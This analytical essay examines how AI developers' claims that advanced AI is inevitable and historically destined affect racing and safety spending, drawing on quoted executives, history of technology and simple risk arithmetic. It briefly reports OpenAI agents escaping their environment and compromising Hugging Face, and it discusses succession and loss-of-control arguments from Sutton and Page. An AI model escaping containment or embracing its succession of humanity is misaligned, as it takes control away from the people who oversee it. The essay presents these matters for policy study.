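# How inevitability and destiny narratives among AI developers shape race dynamics

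## The question, the terms and the competing explanations

Many developers of the most capable AI systems say that advanced AI will arrive whatever any one company does. Many also say that building it will decide humanity's future. Observers disagree about how this talk affects developers' conduct. It may make them more willing to race one another, cut safety work and accept danger. Or it may have very little effect, and only put into words what money and competition would push them to do anyway.

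In September 2026, two prominent people drew opposite conclusions from much the same fear. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026). "The idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd", he wrote, once a person takes in how serious the stakes are. Two days later, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out slowing down. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter.

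Neither man's position is as simple as his quotation. Pachocki calls racing absurd, but he helps run OpenAI, which is trying hard to stay in front. He said the company directs its research toward AI that improves itself because it believes no other course would keep it at the frontier. Bessent gives China as the reason America cannot pause, but he is also negotiating with Beijing. He told an audience in November that the two governments had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) reports that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

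### What the racers are racing toward

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) instead defines the term by the amount of computation used in training, so a developer could meet one definition but not the other. The law covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it places extra duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

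Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Companies define it differently. OpenAI's Charter (2018), its statement of principles, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists. For *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser (2026) interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks it arrived with the first large language models, and Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, who thinks today's systems still fall short because they need so much data and computing power.

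The disagreement over what counts as AGI matters because a race needs an end point. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper critical of the idea that the United States should race, defines racing as acting mainly to speed up one's own development and reach AGI before others. It lists assumptions that would make racing sensible, including that the race has a clear end point and that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower everyone else. If nobody can say what counts as AGI, each company can announce that it has reached it and then keep racing.

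Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The Trump administration uses the word more loosely, as its preferred name for AI in general.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors with little or no human guidance. Der Spiegel (2026) describes it as a loop and reports Anthropic's view that nobody had achieved it yet but that it could come before most institutions were prepared. Partial versions exist. On the day of Pachocki's essay, OpenAI announced that it had built what it calls an automated research intern. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the company was describing how AI speeds up its research while its chief scientist was asking the industry to slow down. The loop matters for a race because a small lead might grow by itself, which makes second place look worse than in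 an ordinary market.

### How a race can shrink the safety margin

To lower the chance of disaster, developers spend weeks testing a model before release, or assign staff and computing power to safety research instead of to building a stronger model. The safety margin is the total time, money and performance they give up this way. Curi and colleagues report that OpenAI recently paused parts of its frontier development after its agents (AI models that carry out computer tasks by themselves) escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The pause delayed OpenAI's work and gave rivals time they could use to advance.

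Race dynamics exist where each developer's wish to be first pushes all of them to move faster or spend less on safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the mechanism. Checking that a system does what people intend slows its developer down, a delay that researchers call an alignment tax. A developer who regards coming second as infinitely bad has a reason to skip the checks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would leave less time for safety research, encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate. It also warns that officials under this pressure might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival.

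OpenAI had the same worry in 2018. In its Charter, it warned of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it.

All of this concerns the expected effects of a race. Evidence that racing has already eroded safety is more limited. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites researchers who resigned from leading laboratories in 2024 because, they said, release schedules were taking precedence over safety. These researchers were in a position to know, but outsiders cannot easily check their accounts, and the accounts do not show what managers believed when they set the schedules.

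### Two claims that people often make together

The inevitability claim is that somebody will build a technology whatever any particular actor does, so one company's or one country's refusal would not prevent it.

The destiny claim is that building the technology is a world-historic task. Speakers often say or imply that the task falls to their own group.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) found versions of both narratives in essays that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published within weeks of each other in 2024. But a person can believe one without the other. Musser describes the small community that worked on AGI in the 1990s, when, as the researcher Ben Goertzel recalls, people thought you were a "nutcase" for even talking about real thinking machines. Someone in that community could have believed in destiny without inevitability, thinking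 that these machines would be the most important thing humans ever made, but that nobody would make them unless a few stubborn people kept at it. An engineer today might believe only in inevitability, assuming that some laboratory will build superintelligence regardless and treating the work as a well-paid job.

The claims of inevitability and destiny are in some tension. If somebody will build the technology in any case, no single company decides whether it exists, so a company's claim to a historic role has to rest on something else, such as how safely the technology arrives or who controls it. Developers can make that claim by arguing that someone worse would otherwise build it.

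### From a belief to a risk

The hypothesis that such claims make AI development more dangerous is really a chain, and each link could fail:

1. A leader holds one of the claims, or repeats it without holding it.
2. Staff inside the company, or rivals outside it, come to believe it.
3. The belief changes what they think caution costs, or what they think it achieves.
4. They take more risk than they would otherwise have taken. They release sooner, test less, or carry on with work they consider dangerous.

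A hypothetical example shows how a belief can change the value of caution. Suppose an executive thinks that a three-month delay would lower the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points if rivals also waited, and not at all if they didn't. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that rivals would wait, she expects the delay to lower the risk by one percentage point. If she is sure that they will go ahead regardless, she expects no reduction, and even a small commercial loss is enough to decide against the delay. The destiny claim increases what she thinks she would lose by waiting. If she believes the future depends on her company developing advanced AI first, she will see a three-month delay as a far greater loss than three months of sales.

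In the example, testing still protects the company against accidents with its own model, whatever its rivals do. Someone who accepts the inevitability claim therefore still has a reason to test her own model, even though she has lost a reason to delay for the world's sake.

It is also uncertain whether listeners believe what leaders tell them. Barkett studied the rhetoric of the two essays and says this cannot establish whether they persuaded readers. Some insiders draw their own conclusions. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 rather than contribute to what he saw as a race between the company and OpenAI to build systems that people may be unable to control.

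### Four other explanations

Developers may be right that their rivals will go ahead, in which case a company that hurries is responding to its actual situation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives this explanation some support by citing a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. However, the count does not show that any programme was close to AGI. *Against racing to AGI* also notes that the case for racing depends on some other actor racing too, or being likely to. If China does not plan to build AGI rapidly, most of the urgency disappears.

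The test of this explanation is whether developers change their behavior when the facts change. Developers who are responding to facts should slow down and sound less certain when they learn that a rival has slowed, fallen behind or accepted limits. If their pace and their claims stay the same whatever they learn about rivals, the belief itself is partly driving their conduct. Showing that the forecast came true would not be enough, because it could be a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that becomes true because people act on it. When each side hurries because it expects the other to hurry, each gives the other evidence for that expectation.

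Money and competition could also produce both the talk and the risk. On this view, a company cuts corners because investors and rivals press it to, and its leaders speak of inevitability to excuse what they were going to do anyway. A researcher might then find the grandest language at the companies with the weakest safety practice, even though the language had not caused the weak practice. The pressure is certainly real. Amodei proposed in September 2026 that companies slow their most powerful models, but Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, observes that his limits depend on the whole industry coordinating, and takes this as an acknowledgment that safety concerns conflict with commercial and geopolitical competition. Alex Bores, a New York legislator whom Curi and colleagues quote, said more bluntly that technology companies have long said one thing in public and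 paid lobbyists to do the opposite.

To separate this account from the hypothesis, researchers need cases where the pressure is the same but the beliefs differ. They could compare two laboratories with similar funding whose leaders disagree, or one company before and after a change of leader. Experiments can separate the two explanations more cleanly by giving participants identical payoffs but different beliefs about their rivals. If conduct in these cases followed the payoffs regardless of beliefs, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

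Some of the talk is plainly salesmanship, and perhaps most of it is. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". When one of them asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI has become a marketing term. Barkett describes a more general version of this reading, in which claims of inevitability support a company's valuation and humanitarian language helps it manage the risk of regulation. He accepts this reading but thinks it is incomplete, because an executive who writes about the fate of civilization is also helping to create the role of humanity's authorized steward, and the executive's interests then grow out of that role. This is plausible, but a close reading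 of two essays cannot show it.

Private evidence would help most here. If leaders make the claims only to sell, they should make them often to investors, customers and legislators, but rarely in internal messages, diaries and sworn testimony. They should also give up little by making them. Yet proof that a leader was insincere would not show that the claims had no effect. A recruit who joins because of an advertisement may believe it more firmly than the person who wrote it, so the beliefs of staff matter as well as those of their employers.

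The remaining explanation reverses the hypothesis and holds that belief in enormous stakes may make people more careful. Pachocki argued along these lines in his remark about racing. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. In *Our principles*, OpenAI likewise expects periods of work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before it goes further. These are statements of intent. The pause after the Hugging Face incident was a concrete action, but it happened only because of a security breach.

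People who share the belief can also act differently from one another. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Coxon left, while Hubinger defended the company as trying its best. Better evidence would show whether people who rate the stakes higher give up more time, money and performance for safety, especially when no accident or regulator forces them to.

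How people respond to high stakes may depend on whether they think they still have a choice. Pachocki and Bessent both think the stakes are about as high as they could be. Pachocki wrote that "we all need to make a conscious choice on how to proceed", and he asked for restraint. Bessent saw no choice and ruled out a pause. If that pattern held widely, the claim that AI is inevitable would be more dangerous than the claim that the stakes are high, because it would turn high stakes from a reason for caution into a reason for haste. Two people are too few to establish this, especially when their jobs differ so much. Bessent serves a president who has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership, and Pachocki is responsible for research on the systems he is warning about.

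## What it means to call advanced AI inevitable

When Scott Bessent said that America could not pause because China would not, he was talking about what one country's restraint would achieve. The remark left open when advanced AI would arrive and what kind of system it would be. People use the word "inevitable" for all of these, and someone with good evidence for one of them can easily slide into asserting the rest. The word covers at least four claims:

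1. Eventual arrival: somebody will build advanced AI at some point.
2. Fixed date: it will arrive at about a certain time, and nothing people do will move that time much.
3. Fixed form: it will be a certain kind of system, for example one that replaces workers instead of assisting them.
4. Individual futility: no single actor's choice makes a difference.

Saying that something will happen on a fixed date is a stronger claim than saying it will happen eventually, because an event can be certain without its date being fixed. Everyone dies eventually, for example, but doctors can often postpone death.

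A forecaster can be confident about when advanced AI will arrive but not what form it will take, or vice versa. For example, someone could be sure that computers will do most office work by 2035 but have no idea whether those computers will act on their own or wait for instructions.

Even if advanced AI will eventually arrive, it doesn't follow that one company's choices make no difference, and the reverse doesn't follow either. One vote almost never changes the result of a large election, yet the voters together decide it. Similarly, one company's refusal to build advanced AI might change nothing, while an agreement among all the companies, or among governments, might change a great deal. A company that cannot prevent AI from arriving may also still be able to make other differences, such as bringing it forward by a year or making the first version safer.

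When many developers call advanced AI inevitable, they mean both that it will eventually be built and that no individual actor can change whether it is built. A person can accept both claims and still think that its timing and form are open.

### Why the technology might come anyway

The oldest evidence comes from inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. *How common is independent discovery?* (Clancy) gives the standard examples, including Newton and Leibniz on calculus and Darwin and Wallace on natural selection. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) draws on a list of 148 such inventions and concludes that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist and does not depend on any single inventor.

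In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further and proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning that several people make them or would have made them, and that discoveries made by only one person are the exceptions that need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* illustrates Merton's reasoning with the eighteenth-century scientist Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death and other people made them again, so his genius cannot explain why science acquired them.

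This is good evidence that a technology will eventually arrive. It also supports the claim that one person giving up makes little difference when others are close behind. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for the telephone patent on the same day in 1876 that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design, so the telephone would hardly have been delayed if Bell had given up. But when the next inventor is ten years behind, one person's decision can change the date by ten years.

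Inventions also seem to come in an order. In *Do Machines Make History?*, Heilbroner (1967) argued that a society cannot reach the steam mill before the hand mill, or nuclear power before electricity. Besides simultaneous invention, he cited as evidence the absence of sudden leaps (nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500) and the willingness of many scientists to predict, in general terms, what technology would be able to do 25 or even 50 years ahead. He explained that people can apply only what they know and build only what their industries can make. James Watt and Matthew Boulton, for example, had the idea of the steam engine but struggled to fit the piston to the cylinder because the metal-working industry they needed barely existed.

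Heilbroner, an economist, said that his evidence made the idea of a fixed sequence plausible but did not prove it, and that such a sequence provides no timetable. Hero of Alexandria, for example, built a steam engine in antiquity, long before anyone used steam to power a mill. Applied to AI, the argument explains why nobody trained a large language model in 1960, but not how soon after the right chips existed somebody had to train one.

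Neither argument explains why a society that dislikes a technology would adopt it. In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism based on military and economic competition. States and firms that adopt powerful technologies tend to survive and expand, while the others copy them or lose ground, even if nobody wants the overall result. This selection works over long periods and across many competitors, so Dafoe thought that technology looks more like an independent force when scholars study it on a large scale, and more like a product of human choices when they look closely. His mechanism supports the claim that a technology will eventually arrive much better than it supports a fixed date, since a difference of a few years is hardly visible on that scale.

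Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, combine these ideas and draw the strongest conclusion from them. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In their view, humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses, like a stream running down into a valley. They cite the Aztecs and the Spanish, who both had irrigation, currency, street grids and tax-collecting bureaucracies when they met, after their civilizations had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. They also estimate that enough computing power to train a GPT-4-level model first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4.

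Barnett and colleagues also argue that the form advanced AI will take is fixed. They expect AI that assists people to give way to AI that replaces them, because assistance always needs a person. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They concede that the date is not fixed, since bans and other barriers can delay a technology, and they present the choice as one between hastening the change and leaving others to start it.

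Dario Amodei's version is more reluctant. "The idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable," wrote Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published in January 2026. His reasons come in steps:

- The formula for powerful AI is so simple that, given enough data and computing power, it almost emerges by itself. Amodei thinks that the invention of the transistor, if not something earlier, probably made it inevitable.
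- A company that holds back achieves little, because its rivals will get there "nearly as fast".
- If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody has a way to enforce an agreement on them.

The first step is that advanced AI will eventually arrive. The second is that restraint by one company would be futile, and the third is that restraint by a whole group of countries would be too. The third is by far the most ambitious, and it rests on a political judgment. A simple recipe for building advanced AI does not settle whether China's government could be persuaded, pressed or paid to accept limits.

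The simplicity of the recipe may also matter less than Amodei suggests, because the chips and chipmaking equipment it requires are scarce. He says democracies could slow autocracies for a few years by denying them both, and in a footnote he describes chip export controls as simple measures that "appear to mostly just work". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings, and this remedy depends on governments being able to change when advanced AI arrives.

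### Where the argument is weaker

A list of 148 simultaneous inventions does not show how common simultaneous invention is. To know that, a researcher would also have to count the inventions that only one person made and those that somebody could have made but nobody did, which leave almost no trace.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools accumulate and an appreciable number of investigators turn their attention to the problem. People who quote Merton tend to omit the condition about attention. Attention depends partly on the internal development of a science and partly on social needs, and funders, governments and researchers themselves can redirect it. Barnett and colleagues quote Merton on multiple discoveries as the dominant pattern, but they write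 that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites are there, without treating attention as one of them.

The most direct reply to Mechanize is *Technocalvinism*, by Luke Drago, a co-founder of the company Workshop Labs. Drago compares the Mechanize view to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before birth who will be saved. His historical examples are mostly of societies that had what they needed to develop a technology but didn't develop it. People in ancient Mesoamerica knew about wheels but built no carts or wagons, even though the Maya built paved roads, one over sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they lacked suitable animals to pull them. Drago answers that people could have pushed handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas.

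The wheel shows that a useful invention can sit unused for centuries, so knowledge and need are not enough to determine when it will be used. It is less helpful as a guide to AI, because Mesoamerican societies had no neighbors with wagons. If Dafoe is right that competition selects technologies, we should expect long delays in isolated societies and short ones among rivals who watch each other closely, as today's AI companies plainly do.

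Drago's argument about AI itself is more relevant. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, although keeping it secret would have been more profitable. Donors committed a billion dollars to OpenAI when it was a nonprofit and they expected no return. OpenAI released ChatGPT although most people there doubted it would succeed. Drago believes that such choices brought general AI decades closer. An effect that large is hard to establish, because rivals might have taken similar steps soon afterwards. But a smaller effect would still be evidence that the arrival date isn't fixed and that a single company's actions can change it.

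Scholars of the social shaping of technology have concentrated on how users, firms and governments influence which design of a technology wins. Ruth Schwartz Cowan's history of the refrigerator is a well-known example. In the 1920s, American manufacturers were developing gas refrigerators that had no motor and made almost no noise. In her account, electric models won largely because General Electric and a few other big companies had far more money to develop and promote them. American kitchens would still have had refrigerators if gas models had won, and those refrigerators might well have been quieter.

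To show that inventions arrive in clusters, Heilbroner quoted a count of 21 basically different means of flying and four ways to make uranium explosive. If so many designs can do the same job, we can know that the job will get done without knowing which design will do it. *Keep The Future Human* argues that AI developers can likewise choose from many architectures that fall between narrow systems, which do one thing superhumanly well, and fully general ones.

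If the form a technology takes is not fixed, the order in which technologies arrive is not entirely fixed either. Drago sees no reason why tools for attacking computer networks must come before tools for defending them. Differential technological development, the idea that people should speed up technologies that make the world safer and hold back dangerous ones, assumes that this order can be changed. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

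The historian Thomas Hughes proposed the idea of technological momentum, a position between determinism and social shaping. He argued that people can easily shape a young technology, but that it becomes much harder to redirect as it gains factories and the trained staff, investors and customers who need it to continue. Hughes described how the German chemical company BASF, having learned to make ammonia at high pressure, looked for other products that would use the same skills and equipment, and ended up making synthetic petrol.

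Momentum would explain why AI feels unstoppable to people inside the industry, even if it was not unstoppable from the start. Amodei describes something similar when he calls AI a "glittering prize" and says that even simple safeguards are hard to impose with trillions of dollars at stake. On Hughes's account, each year of building makes restraint harder the next year, so a person who says "nothing can stop this now" may be describing the result of earlier decisions, some made by people who said at the time that they had no choice. Dotson (2015) is among the scholars who study how a technology comes to seem unavoidable, and who see an antidemocratic slant in determinism because it takes such decisions out of public hands.

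Heilbroner similarly thought that technology behaved like an independent force in societies that had unleashed technical change but had only rudimentary means of controlling it. He saw determinism as a problem of a particular period, one that would last until the public gained far more control over technology than it had in 1967.

### Technologies that people delayed or left unbuilt

Katja Grace and AI Impacts, the research group she helped to found, have collected cases in which people held back from technologies they had reasons to pursue, including nuclear power, human cloning, geoengineering, some vaccine trials, and the recombinant DNA experiments that biologists paused in the 1970s. These cases show that people do not always build whatever they can, but how far they apply to AI depends on why people held back in each case.

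In the United States, nuclear power nearly stopped expanding for decades, although it offered large economic benefits. Barnett and colleagues think we can learn little from this, because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams could supply the same electricity at about the same cost. Reactors also take far longer than AI systems to earn back their investment. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later, which makes it harder to win policymakers' support for strict rules. The American slowdown did not stop France from getting most of its electricity from reactors. The case therefore shows that a large country can hold back a profitable technology within its own borders when it has alternatives.

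Whether alternatives exist depends partly on policy, though. Drago points out that wind and solar power could not compete with fossil fuels until governments and investors had supported them through years of losses. Similarly, if narrow AI systems could provide most of the medical and scientific benefits of general AI, countries that declined to build general AI would give up much less than Barnett and colleagues suppose. They would presumably reply with the room-cleaning argument, that anything short of full automation leaves a human bottleneck. Nobody has yet measured how much of AI's value depends on removing that bottleneck.

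Scientists in many countries could have pursued human cloning, but no country has made a practice of it. Barnett and colleagues accept this as an apparent counterexample to inevitability, but point out that cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to give anybody a competitive advantage, and that it became feasible only about a generation ago. Their argument seems right. Demand for cloning is weak, the payoff is remote and many people find the idea repugnant, so countries have given up almost nothing by holding back. Frontier AI already earns large sums, and we can't tell from cloning whether restraint can survive that.

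Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for both sides. Barnett and colleagues treat them as the true test because nothing else provides the same power, and they note that many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. But President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and only nine do today. Sweden and South Korea abandoned weapons programmes, and South Africa dismantled its bombs. The bomb arrived quickly once physicists knew it was possible, which supports the view that such technologies eventually arrive. But it spread far more slowly than informed people expected, and governments deliberately slowed it.

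Conditions that AI may lack made that restraint easier. Enriching uranium takes large plants that inspectors can look for, and several countries that gave up the bomb relied on an American promise to defend them. Training a frontier model also takes rare equipment, which is why Amodei puts his hopes in chip controls. But anyone who obtains a trained model's file can copy it, which isn't possible with a warhead.

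Drago objects that Mechanize can explain away any case by calling the advantage decisive when a society builds a technology and small when it holds back. The objection has some merit. Analysts can avoid the problem by judging how large the advantage is, how soon it would arrive, and what substitutes exist before looking at whether the society built the technology. By those standards, commercial AI is very hard to restrain, harder than cloning or nuclear power.

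Holding back may be less hard for the most dangerous systems. The Mechanize rule covers technologies that give quick and overwhelming advantages to those who adopt them. Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, argues that one side in a traditional arms race can at least in theory pull ahead and win, but the ultimate winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason to hold back from a system it could not control, even if its rivals went ahead.

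### What a delay could be worth

Even if advanced AI is certain to arrive eventually, a later arrival can be safer. For example, if arrival in 2030 carried a 20% chance of disaster, and each further year of preparation lowered that by two percentage points, arrival in 2033 would carry a 14% chance.

The same figures can be used to estimate the effect of one company's actions. If a company leaves the race and its rivals build the technology a month later than it would have, its departure makes a difference of about a sixth of a point. If its work speeds up the whole field by six months, it adds a full point. Amodei wrote that others would build AI "nearly as fast", where "nearly" allows for whatever difference a single company makes to the date.

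Delay also postpones benefits, and Barnett and colleagues mention medical cures that could greatly extend the lives of billions of people. About 60 million people die each year. On the extreme assumption, in their favor, that advanced AI would end all death on the day it arrived, a three-year delay would lead to about 180 million deaths. If the disaster in the example killed everyone alive, about eight billion people, lowering its risk by six percentage points would prevent 480 million expected deaths. On these assumptions, the delay is worthwhile as long as each year of preparation lowers the risk by more than about three quarters of a percentage point.

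The real rate could be lower than that. People might waste the extra years. Computing power could accumulate during a slowdown, so that capabilities jump abruptly when work resumes. If only the careful developers delayed, someone worse might take the lead, which is a separate argument for building and needs its own examination. Any of these could make waiting pointless or even harmful, but they are claims about what would happen during the delay and do not follow from the premise that AI is coming.

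Amodei reasons the same way in his essay. He wants chip controls because they would give democracies a few years' buffer, which they could use to build powerful AI more carefully. Barnett and colleagues want to speed up instead, and close their essay by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Their case also requires that the benefits of early arrival outweigh the risks. They assert that the upside of full automation will probably far exceed the downside, but they don't estimate the chance of disaster or how much a few more years of preparation would reduce it.

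## How AI developers describe their work as destiny or historic mission

If somebody will build advanced AI anyway, that alone gives no particular person a reason to build it. Many developers find the reason in the meaning of the work, and what they say about it comes in three main versions:

1. AI is the next stage of history.
2. A particular group, usually the speaker's own, must guide its arrival.
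3. AI is humanity's rightful successor.

These beliefs have different implications for risk. Someone who thinks only that AI will open a new stage of history has no special reason to want one company to win. Someone who thinks their own company must guide the change will see a rival's victory as a loss for the world. Someone who sees AI as a rightful successor may not think that losing control of it would be a disaster.

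### AI as the next stage of history

In "The Intelligence Age", an essay of September 2024, Sam Altman named the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, and wrote that the path to the next age was "paved with compute, energy, and human will". He was confident about the remaining difficulties. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) quotes him as writing, "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems." (Deep learning is the method of training large neural networks behind today's AI.)

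Nine months later, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole past which nothing can return. The singularity is an older idea that the futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized in a 2005 book. According to Fortune (2026), Kurzweil expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045. Altman's version is calmer than the name suggests. He expects that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, and he describes progress as "one smooth curve" that looks steep only to people looking ahead.

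In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei guessed that powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He also argued that ordinary intuitions about fairness and cooperation eventually lead to democracy and the rule of law. He thought humanity "was already headed" there, if not inevitably, and that AI would help it arrive sooner.

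By January 2026, Amodei was using a darker image. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity is entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", which implies that humanity cannot avoid the test but could still fail it. He imagined the same story playing out on thousands of planets, with some civilizations surviving and others not.

In *Personal Superintelligence*, a July 2025 letter, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, called superintelligence a new era in some ways and "just a continuation of historical trends" in others. His example was the move away from farming, which occupied 90% of people 200 years ago.

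### The people who must guide it

Zuckerberg's letter is also the clearest example of a leader giving his own company a historic task. He wrote that the rest of the decade was likely to be "the decisive period" for whether superintelligence becomes a tool for personal empowerment or a force for replacing large parts of society. He said that others in the industry wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living "on a dole of its output", while Meta wanted to empower individuals and had "the resources and the expertise" to build what that required. A reader who accepts all of this has a strong reason to want Meta to build superintelligence first.

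Altman wrote that "the whole industry, not just OpenAI" was building "a brain for the world", though he also called OpenAI a superintelligence research company "before anything else". He planned to solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any person, company or country control too much of it.

Amodei closed his 2024 essay by saying that "we" had the opportunity to play "some small role" in making a better world real. In 2026 he gave "those closest to the technology" the task of telling the truth about humanity's situation. He most wants democracies to be in front.

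What a leader can give up without contradicting himself depends on whose mission he says it is. If it belongs to the democracies or to the industry, one company can fall behind another without putting the mission at risk, and companies in the group can agree to slow down together, but every month Meta loses matters if the mission is Meta's alone.

### AI as humanity's successor

The best-known argument about AI succeeding humanity took place at a party in Napa Valley. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was there, described it in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, held that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that people should let digital minds go free. Elon Musk kept asking how Page could be confident that such minds would not destroy everything people care about. Page called Musk a "specieist", meaning someone who treats a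 form of life as inferior because it is made of silicon.

Musk has often retold the story as one of his reasons for helping to found OpenAI, whose founding emails also show concern about Google. However, both accounts come from men who were already alarmed about AI, and Page has said little publicly about the argument. The story is good evidence of what Musk thought Page believed, but weaker evidence of Page's actual beliefs.

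Richard Sutton has argued for succession under his own name. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honor. In 2023 he told an AI conference in Shanghai that people should prepare for succession and not fear it. He set out his reasoning in steps in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

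- No government or organization speaks for humanity as a whole, so nobody can settle how the world should be run.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates.
- They will not stop at the human level.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The last step in Sutton's argument is the most doubtful. The cleverest people do not generally run countries or own the most property, because laws and alliances also determine who holds power. A much larger gap in ability might overcome these obstacles, but Sutton would need to show this.

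Even if every step of the argument is right, it shows only that AI will take over, not that people should welcome it. Sutton treats welcoming it as a matter of attitude. He thinks people can choose to see AI systems as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified.

Musk makes a similar prediction, but without the pride. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Musk has said for more than a decade that humans will be "like pet Labradors" after superintelligence, and that he has backed technology to connect brains to computers so that people can keep up.

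How developers view the replacement of humanity by AI matters for risk because it changes how much they think would be lost. Suppose a project carries a 10% chance that AI permanently replaces humanity. Someone who thinks replacement would destroy everything of value would put the expected loss at 10% of the value of the future, while someone who thinks AI successors would preserve 80% of that value would put it at 2%. The second person could accept five times the probability of replacement for the same benefit without being more reckless by their own standards.

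### Leaders who reject this language

Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, told *The New York Times* in 2024 that talk of AGI was about creating God, and that as an atheist he did not believe in it. Mistral had much less money than the American companies, so dismissing their goal also suited its interests.

In Meta's August 2026 letter, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg attacked his rivals' language. He wrote that he did not understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs "and much of humanity’s relevance would rush to build that future", as Fortune (2026) reports. He compared AI to earlier progress, writing that "Humanity has witnessed many transformative advances" and that each time people had come out with more prosperity, health and freedom (quoted in Axios' *Zuckerberg*, 2026). Although he rejects the idea that AI will make people irrelevant,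 he still presents Meta as working at a turning point. The letter begins by calling this "an incredible moment in history" and describes who gets superintelligence, and what for, as "the defining questions of our age".

An uncomfortable answer to the question he asks his rivals is that someone who expects AI to make people irrelevant might still hurry to build it if they are sure it is coming anyway and think they would handle it better than others.

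Amodei also objects to prophecy, writing in a footnote to his 2026 essay that "prophecies of salvation and prophecies of doom are unhelpful for confronting the real world". In the main text he called the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". Yet he wrote in the same essay that the creation of powerful AI was probably inevitable.

The two positions are consistent, because a technology can be certain to arrive while its results remain open. But Amodei's reason for distrusting talk of inevitable doom also applies to talk of inevitable arrival. If people who are sure of disaster stop trying to prevent it, people who are sure that nobody can slow AI down will presumably stop trying to slow it down. He does not explain why only the first belief should be self-fulfilling.

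### What close readings of the rhetoric found

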